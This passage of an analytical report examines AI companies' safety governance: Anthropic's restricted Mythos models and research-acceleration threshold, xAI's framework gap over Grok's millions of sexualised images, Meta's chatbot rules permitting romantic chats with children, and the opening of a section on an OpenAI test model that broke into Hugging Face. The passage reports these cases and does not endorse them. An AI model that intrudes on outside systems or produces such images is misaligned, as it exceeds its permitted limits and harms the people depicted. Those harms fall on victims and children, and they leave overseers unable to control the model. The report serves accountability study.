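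Anthropic released a model of the same class sooner than that, on 9 June, in two configurations. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with added safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and the company offered it to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

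The June release restricted certain tasks instead of the whole model. The public can use the model's other abilities, but this approach depends on filters that can recognise dangerous requests. Hacking requests are hard to classify because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or from a thief. Stricter filters stop more attackers but also obstruct honest security engineers who are not among the trusted partners. In April, Anthropic could control the risk mainly by choosing its customers, but for Fable 5 it also had to show that its filters would withstand attempts to defeat them.

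### Observed and expected acceleration

Anthropic tracks automated research because AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger sooner. Its policy sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is for models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

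A doubling means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, since they may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

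Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The model's gains were above the previous trend, but the company attributed them to other causes. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR criticised a survey of staff for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

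Anthropic's next risk report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that METR had seen a private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

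On the same day, METR published a broader study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study, drawing on internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

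That range is so much wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2 that nobody could tell from observation alone whether the factor was above or below 2. METR's measure also differs from the policy's, which covers AI's abilities in general and compares their pace of progress with progress made with little help from AI.

Five days later, in an amendment dated 10 November to the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", and no longer on observations of its current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the company's research is going.

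A good argument for counting expected effects is that a company can take a long time to recognise an acceleration from its results. Suppose a company doubles its pace on 1 January, releases a model every four months and needs three models to distinguish the new trend from chance. It will recognise the change at the end of December, after making two years' worth of progress at its old pace. Safeguards that take months to build would arrive even later. In an earlier amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterwards.

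But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR had access to much of Anthropic's evidence, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic does not say in the prospectus which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. If a company's own forecast is enough to meet a threshold, the company can also put off making that forecast until a convenient time. Anthropic had mixed incentives, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors about serious risks but may also benefit if they believe its research is speeding up.

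It's not yet clear what the determination will change. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and submit its risk reports to outside review. These measures don't stop development, but the policy also commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment of "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross the threshold. The commitment includes a model the company "will imminently develop", so much depends on how soon it expects one. It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

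### Risk relative to competitors

The frameworks' weapons thresholds measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds, against a fixed baseline. But a company can also compare its model with its competitors' current ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the frameworks of at least six companies explicitly or implicitly allowed this: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company might then relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

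Under this reasoning, if one company refuses to help a determined criminal and another's equally capable model agrees, the first company's refusal took effort and protected almost nobody. The first company may also lose customers to the less careful one, which then has more money to build its next model. OpenAI attached conditions to its version of the rule. It would relax safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, would keep them stronger than the other developer's, and would acknowledge the change publicly.

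How much harm a company adds by relaxing its safeguards depends on what people would do otherwise. Suppose the safeguards prevent n harmful uses a year when no alternative exists, and a share f of the people they turn away would get the same help from a competitor. Dropping the safeguards then adds

n × (1 − f)

harmful uses. If n is 1,000 and f is 0.9, as it might be for criminals who shop around, the company adds 100. Accidents are different. A person who asks a chatbot about a medicine dose and gets a safe answer doesn't go looking for a dangerous one, so f is close to 0 and the company adds nearly all 1,000. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about bad health advice and help with suicide, which probably increase with the number of users, whatever other companies do. They add that people can combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone.

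A company also has to know its competitor's model well enough to make the comparison. Even its own model can be hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company knows much less about a competitor's model, and the competitor may keep some of its safeguards secret. If the company overestimates what that model can do or underestimates the safeguards on it, it will relax its own safeguards without good reason.

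Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each new release is allowed to carry 5% more risk than the previous competitor's model, ten releases can raise the risk by 63% without any company breaking its rule. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Aviation, however, has a regulator that can impose the same standard on everyone. Anthropic defends the current form of its policy by arguing that, where no regulator does this for AI, a company that holds to a fixed standard may lose its influence over how the technology develops.

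Anthropic's policy contains some protection against a gradual decline in safety standards. The company must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk competitors already pose. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

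The policy commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model, if necessary, in only two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it has to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it has to match their precautions. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation the policy's introduction warns about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

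The choice of baseline could change a decision to restrict a model like Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so a comparison with competitors would have supported the restriction. By September, OpenAI's Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A company that measured risk only against competitors would then have had less reason to restrict a model like Mythos Preview, even though it could still do as much damage to an unpatched system as in April.

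## A harm outside the safety framework: Grok's sexualised images

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of a danger that its main safety policy did not cover. The framework at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also had a gap at the end of 2025, but there a harmful feature reached the public. Users of X, the social network that xAI owned, asked the chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, and Grok posted the resulting images publicly. xAI restricted the feature in stages over the next two weeks, while regulators began to open investigations.

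### The feature and the restrictions

In late December 2025, users discovered that Grok would follow prompts such as "put her in a bikini". According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, Musk joined in at first by reposting pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, a repost of an article in The Independent, says users could undress the people in them and put them in sexual positions.

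X first responded with a warning. At the start of January, its Safety account wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, the company limited the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not stop subscribers from doing so.

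Technical limits on using Grok to undress people in images followed on 14 January. xAI said they applied to all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after X had restricted the feature. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content was still on the Grok platform.

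### How many images

One of the two main estimates of the scale comes from the New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), which found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in eleven days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that share gives about 3 million. This total is higher than the other count partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. The CCDH's estimate for women alone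 was almost 2 million, which is fairly close to the other count.

The CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images sexualised children. That estimate rests on about 101 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes in judging age from a picture would add to the uncertainty. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the CCDH did not see the original photos or the prompts and did not determine who had consented. The CCDH's figures therefore count sexualised images but do not show how many were made without consent.

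Grok's sexualised images were common enough to show up in a small sample, unlike the wrong medicine doses in the invented case. If 65% of Grok's images were sexualised, the chance of picking ten at random and finding none was about 1 in 36,000. Sexualised images of children were rarer, at about 1 in 200, but a reviewer who looked at 600 images would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A platform-wide prevalence figure could still have hidden the problem, because Grok's pictures were probably a small share of everything people viewed on X.

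### What xAI's framework covered

The *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025) was in force when the feature appeared. It set out xAI's approach to "significant risks" from models such as Grok and covered two categories of risk.

| | Malicious use | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | A model that escapes its developers' control or has harmful values |
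| Tests | Virology, laboratory methods, knowledge useful for weapons, hacking | Lying under pressure, sycophancy |
| Limit for release | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry | Is dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse, standing instructions, filters for weapons and cyberterrorism | Training for honesty, instructions not to deceive |

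The framework contained nothing about sexual images, consent or children. The nearest provision was a "basic refusal policy", under which xAI trained its models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime that risked severe harm to others. Making sexual images of a child would plausibly count as such a crime. But xAI set no limit on how often a model could break this policy, and its numerical limit for malicious use covered only biology and chemistry.

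The framework excluded the images because of the type of harm they caused, regardless of the amount. It focused on damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. If each of the 1.8 million images of women had caused $600 worth of harm, the total would have exceeded $1 billion, but the images still would not have counted.

xAI also wrote that it monitored Grok's public conversations on X and responded rapidly to "risks such as the kind contemplated herein". The images appeared in exactly the place that xAI said it was watching. However, staff who followed the text literally would have been looking for other dangers. The provision for shutting down a system was similarly narrow, since it applied when continued operation would make a catastrophic event more likely.

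On 30 December, one day after the photo feature appeared, xAI (2025) replaced this document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. The new version kept both numerical limits and adopted the definition of catastrophic risk from the Californian law that OpenAI's newer framework was also written to meet. The definition requires mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, and also one of three things: expert-level help with weapons, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. It does not cover a user asking Grok to undress a classmate in a photo.

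xAI promised in the new version to update its framework before launching major new capabilities and in response to incidents. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published three months after the outcry, the company still assessed safety under the headings of malicious use and loss of control. The version of 30 June 2026, by xAI (2026), added harmful manipulation as a risk and mentioned that severe harms could affect "fundamental rights". It still did not mention sexualised images.

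### Rules that applied before and after launch

Other rules addressed the images, but mostly as misconduct by users. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited customers from depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner or sexualising children, and X's rules banned sharing intimate images without the subject's consent. These rules did not clearly cover every image, because a photo of a clothed woman edited to show her in a bikini may humiliate her without being pornographic.

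| Document | How it treats the images | When it applies | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's risk framework | No specific provision | Before release and during use | Delay a model that exceeds a limit |
| xAI's acceptable use policy | Misuse by a customer | After a prompt | Punish the user |
| X's content rules | A forbidden post | After publication | Remove the post, punish the user |
| EU Digital Services Act | A risk created by the platform | Before a feature with a critical effect on risk | Require a report to the regulator |
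| UK Online Safety Act | A risk of illegal content | Before a significant change | Require an updated risk assessment |

Punishing users is a weak remedy when the company's own software makes the image. A trust-and-safety team can suspend the person who wrote the prompt, but Grok will still make similar images for other users, and the victim's picture may already have spread.

The two laws came closest to a launch gate. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission said it would examine whether X had sent it a risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, is considering whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Both duties would have required the company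 to write down, before launch, what people might do with a tool that edits strangers' photos, though neither would have required X to wait for a regulator's permission.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that none of the three annual risk reports X published under the Act mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. To protect minors, X concentrated on checking users' ages and controlling their access. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission has not yet decided that question.

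xAI's framework covered the Grok model but omitted the harm from sexualised images. X's reports included that harm but did not cover the model. Both companies belonged to the same group, so its management could have ensured that the model was assessed for this harm.

### The safety team and xAI's own limits

Grok's safety team, responsible for preventing major harms, had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle takes this figure from a Washington Post report on internal documents and contrasts it with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of the year. The figure presumably leaves out X's content moderators, and it doesn't show whether the safety staff saw the photo feature before launch or objected to it. A team of that size could have tried a few hundred prompts on one feature, but it would have struggled to do this for every new feature while also testing whether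 models would help with weapons.

More staff would not have been enough if managers were free to disregard the results. A week after xAI published the August framework, it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the 50% limit for release, according to the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be fair reasons, and the framework allowed xAI to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark had identified. But the numerical limit had not stopped this launch, so a limit on sexualised images might not have stopped one either.

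Virginia and Oregon allege a more deliberate failure. They sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, arguing that the companies disregarded safety while building and releasing Grok, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is a defendant. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired article, the states claim that the companies chose weak safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals, and Virginia says the companies saw a "market opportunity" in sexualised images of real people.

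The complaints also cite safety instructions to presume good faith and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" means a minor. Those words can describe adults, but the instruction determines in advance who is harmed by a mistake. Wrongly refusing a request denies an adult user a picture, while wrongly complying may sexualise a child. Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026) notes that the states' allegations remain unproven.

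### Investigations so far

Canada's privacy commissioner was the first to reach a conclusion, finding in June 2026 that X and xAI had both broken federal privacy law, which requires valid consent to use people's personal information. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI had launched the tool without proper safeguards and agreed to only some of the commissioner's recommendations. One recommendation was to suspend the tool until protections were in place, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada used the case to call for a law letting it impose fines and issue orders.

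Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and has made no findings against X. Three weeks into the investigation, it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, as Digital Policy Alert records, so the British case concerns only X. It then tested X and Grok with accounts it controlled. In October, it narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that had let some unverified users see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says a company that fails in its duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X would first receive a provisional decision and a chance to reply.

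The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. This weakens any defence that it is hard to guess what the person in the photo wants.

The European Commission's case was also still open in early December. Since 2 December, a new EU rule has barred providers from putting an AI system on the European market without adequate technical safeguards against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement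 framework.

### Whether a safety framework should cover such harm

Companies have good reasons to keep frontier safety frameworks narrow. They designed the frameworks for severe risks and were already publishing them voluntarily when sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as METR recounts. The specialists who test whether a model could help make a virus have no particular expertise in intimate-image abuse. Capability thresholds also suit this harm poorly, because an image model doesn't need to be especially powerful to undress someone in a photo, so it is more useful to test whether the model refuses. If a framework covered every harm, frequent problems could take up the time that staff need for rare disasters.

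This defence works only if another team has the duty to look for the remaining harms and the power to delay a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a launch, but it did have a procedure for testers to raise doubts and for managers to consider them. For Grok's photo feature, the public record contains rules for punishing users and risk reports that left Grok out. xAI added technical limits within 16 days of the feature's launch, which suggests that at least some of them could have been added beforehand.

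xAI's framework was also broader than the defence implies. It covered sycophancy and ordinary dishonesty, neither of which is catastrophic in itself, because xAI believed that they could make a loss of control more likely. A company that tests whether its chatbot flatters people could also test whether it undresses them, either in the same framework or in a separate one for its consumer products.

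Vergnolle argues that the gap was deliberate. She writes that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". If she is right, a better definition of risk would have helped mainly by making the choice harder to hide. Under its June 2026 framework, xAI may reassess a model after a serious incident or when integrating the model into the company's systems materially increases risk. Connecting a photo editor to a social network could meet the second condition, but xAI decides whether it does.

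## Meta's rules for chatbots and its automated risk reviews

xAI's safety framework had no rule about sexualised images. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had more than 200 pages of rules about what its chatbots could write and draw, and some of them allowed romantic conversations with children. In 2025 the company was also changing who assesses the risks of new features. In most cases, product teams would answer a questionnaire and an automated system would tell them which risks to address.

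### The content standard

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) made Meta's chatbot rules, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", public on 14 August 2025. Meta confirmed they were authentic. The rules told staff and contractors which answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to Global News' repost of the Reuters article, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

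Meta used examples to show where the limits were.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation; remarks on a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| False claims | An article saying that a living British royal has a disease, with a note that this is untrue | The same article without the note |
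| Celebrities | Taylor Swift holding an enormous fish, in answer to a request for a topless picture | Taylor Swift topless |
| Violence | A boy punching a girl in the face | One girl impaling another |

In one example that Meta's rules listed as acceptable, a chatbot effusively complimented a shirtless eight-year-old. The limit on sexual descriptions applied only to children under 13, not to teenagers.

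Most of these rules resemble those a social network applies to its users' posts. A network has a reason to tolerate ugly posts, because removing one silences its writer. That reason is much weaker for a chatbot, whose words come from the company. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that producing troubling material differs morally and technically from letting a user post it, although the law is still unsettled.

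After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and conceded that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters asked about and declined to release the new version. Senator Markey asked Meta in a letter for a copy of the standard and urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots until it could show they were safe (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

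A passage could be an error even after three departments had approved it, because people who approve a 200-page document may not read every example. But the contractors who used the document had to follow its examples, even if they conflicted with Meta's other policies.

### How a minimum can become a permission

Meta noted in the standard that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the rules set only a minimum. But a contractor who can only label answers acceptable or unacceptable cannot record that an acceptable answer is still bad. If developers then choose among the acceptable answers by how much users like them, the model may learn to give answers that barely meet the minimum.

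In an invented example, a user asks for a joke about a colleague. The model can write a mild joke, a humiliating one or one with a racial slur, which users rate at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The rules prohibit only the slur, so the humiliating joke has the highest score of those allowed. If reviewers grade the jokes for cruelty and subtract 0, 0.3 and 1 from the ratings, the scores become 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, and the mild joke has the highest score.

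Product managers can make the same mistake without any training signal. If the legal department has approved romantic conversations as acceptable, a manager who wants a more engaging companion can assume the question is settled, although the lawyers may have meant only that they were not bad enough to prohibit.

### Objections inside Meta

The best evidence of how Meta made these decisions comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed in 2023 over the design of Meta's social networks and its failure to protect children from predators. According to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025), Torrez won the right in November 2025 to include records about chatbots, although Meta had called including them so close to the trial "entirely infeasible."

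The state filed internal emails and messages in January 2026. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a repost of a Reuters article, describes them, but its headline wrongly attributes the claim to a court. The state made the claim, relying on employees' accounts of what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had decided. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages the state cited.

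In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbot characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for this and predicted a public backlash. Sinha and Davis objected to how the product treated children, while Clegg was at least partly concerned about the company's reputation.

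Zuckerberg seems to have worried more about restricting the chatbots too much. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and "non-censorship". *Today's Articles (19/8/2025)* (kermit, 2025) reproduces a news report in which two unnamed people said he had scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

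The safety staff won some arguments. According to another message from February 2024, Zuckerberg thought Meta should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Stone cited this in Meta's defence and accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". But in March 2024, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18. One of them said that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the generative-AI group had refused, citing "Mark's decision".

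These messages only weakly support the idea that product teams mistook a minimum standard for permission. None of the messages Reuters quoted shows a product manager relying on the content standard. They suggest that senior executives wanted chatbots to be romantic but not explicit, which is close to where the standard drew the line. The standard may therefore have been an executive decision written up as instructions for contractors. Some of the chatbots' behaviour also broke the standard. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that they engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages and gave graphic descriptions of children's bodies, which even these permissive rules prohibited for children under 13.

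Meta had several warnings before it changed the rules. Its safety staff had objected more than a year earlier, and in May 2025 attorneys general cited the Journal's findings in a letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). The company removed the passages on children only when a reporter asked about them in August. It then stopped its chatbots from having romantic conversations or discussing self-harm with teenagers, according to The Decoder (2025). Meta also gave contractors stricter guidelines. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes them from a copy obtained by Business Insider. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version.

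In the New Mexico case, a jury found that Meta had hidden the extent of the mental-health harm its apps caused and returned a $375 million verdict, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The judge also ordered new safeguards for children, as ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports. The verdict was about the apps in general, so it doesn't settle the dispute over the chatbots.

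### Who reviews a new feature

Meta released its AI companions in early 2024, when people still carried out nearly all of its risk reviews. A year later, it began to automate them. The NPR article *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) used internal documents to show that Meta expected to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. The table compares the old process with that plan and with the account of the programme that Michel Protti, the executive in charge, gave in March 2026.

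| | Before 2025 | Plan of May 2025 | Protti's account of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the project | Staff, on standard forms that could take hours | The product team, in a questionnaire | AI fills in key documents in advance |
| Who identifies the risks | Human reviewers | An AI-driven system, in an "instant decision" | AI makes a first pass in most cases |
| Who confirms that the feature is ready | Human reviewers | The product team, after meeting the listed requirements | Experts check the AI's work for accuracy |
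| What reaches a human reviewer | Nearly everything | Projects with new risks, or those for which the team wants advice | Novel and high-impact cases |

Reviewers could previously hold back an update by withholding approval, but a product team that meets the new system's requirements can now usually launch without asking anyone. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits them. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

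Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applies rules that people have written in advance, such as when a product must delete data. If the system flags a problem, or if no rule covers the subject, the case goes to a person.

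Part of this dispute is about what counts as making a decision. If a person writes the rule and software determines that it applies to a particular feature, each has made part of the decision. A more practical disagreement is about who sends a case to a human reviewer. According to Allyn and Bond, the product team chooses which cases to send, whereas Sherman described a system that refers cases automatically. Even in Sherman's version, the system depends on the information the team provides, so a rule about deleting data can't help if the team hasn't noticed that its feature stores any.

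### The arguments for and against automation

Meta's case for automated reviews rests largely on scale. Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) reports that the company carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year and must follow hundreds of data-protection laws. An automated system can check every project against the same list of requirements, while two reviewers may disagree or forget one. It can also examine a feature while engineers are still writing the code, when changes are easier to make. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people check the systems.

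Former employees mostly object to giving product teams so much of the risk review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that some automation would help. But he pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products and not mainly on privacy. He said self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A product team can also miss a risk in good faith, as OpenAI's did when it launched a flattering version of ChatGPT because its user metrics were good.

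An employee close to the reviews told NPR that the reviewers "provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong". That perspective matters most for harms that no rule covers. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), who work for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, go further in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* and argue that AI is unsuited to risk assessment in general. Their objection applies less to Sherman's data-deletion example, where a computer may well be more reliable than a tired reviewer.

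The chatbot case complicates both sides' arguments. Human staff saw the danger of romantic companions and objected, yet Meta went ahead, so human review doesn't help much if executives can ignore it. But the consistency of automated review is an advantage only if the rules are good. An automated system that followed Meta's content standard would have approved romantic conversations with children every time, because the written rules allowed them.

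### The system in 2026

Meta cut its review staff in October 2025. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relays a New York Times report, says that most of those let go had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. AI would review low-risk updates first and human auditors would check them later, while people would still review high or novel risks. In a memo quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, Protti told staff that because of better technology "we don't need as many roles". According to The Week, reports attributed the cuts to executives' frustration that the team was slowing product development.

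By March 2026, Meta had expanded its privacy review into a company-wide programme that also covers safety and security. Protti described manual work as "the fallback — not the default". He called the new reviews faster and more accurate, but gave no error rates, audit results or comparison with the human reviewers they replaced.

An audit could easily miss serious mistakes. Suppose Meta reviews 30,000 projects a year and automates 27,000 of those reviews, and the system overlooks a serious risk once in 500 cases. That makes 54 launches a year with a serious risk that the review missed. If auditors examine a random 2% of the automated reviews, or 540, they should expect to find about one of the 54, and they have a 34% chance of finding none. They could improve their chances by sampling more projects that involve children or sensitive data, but an audit after launch would still come too late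 to protect the first users.

The same figures would not prove that automation had made reviews worse, because human reviewers might have missed 80 of the risks. To find out, Meta could give the system and a group of experienced reviewers the same set of past projects, including some that later caused harm, and compare what each missed. Both should see only the product teams' original descriptions, so that hindsight doesn't affect the results.

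Meta's $5 billion privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, requires independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance. Those audits concern privacy, so they may not show whether the automated system recognises a chatbot that could harm a child. Enforcement of the settlement is also in dispute. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta argued that a federal court in Washington, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over it, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

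## OpenAI's early warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

During an internal test in July 2026, a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour three times in the previous seven weeks, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote a technical report on the incident and summarised it in a post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the AI agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the evaluator that also examined the pace of Anthropic's research, and Greenblatt for Redwood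 Research, which studies AI safety.

### The test and the scale of the attack

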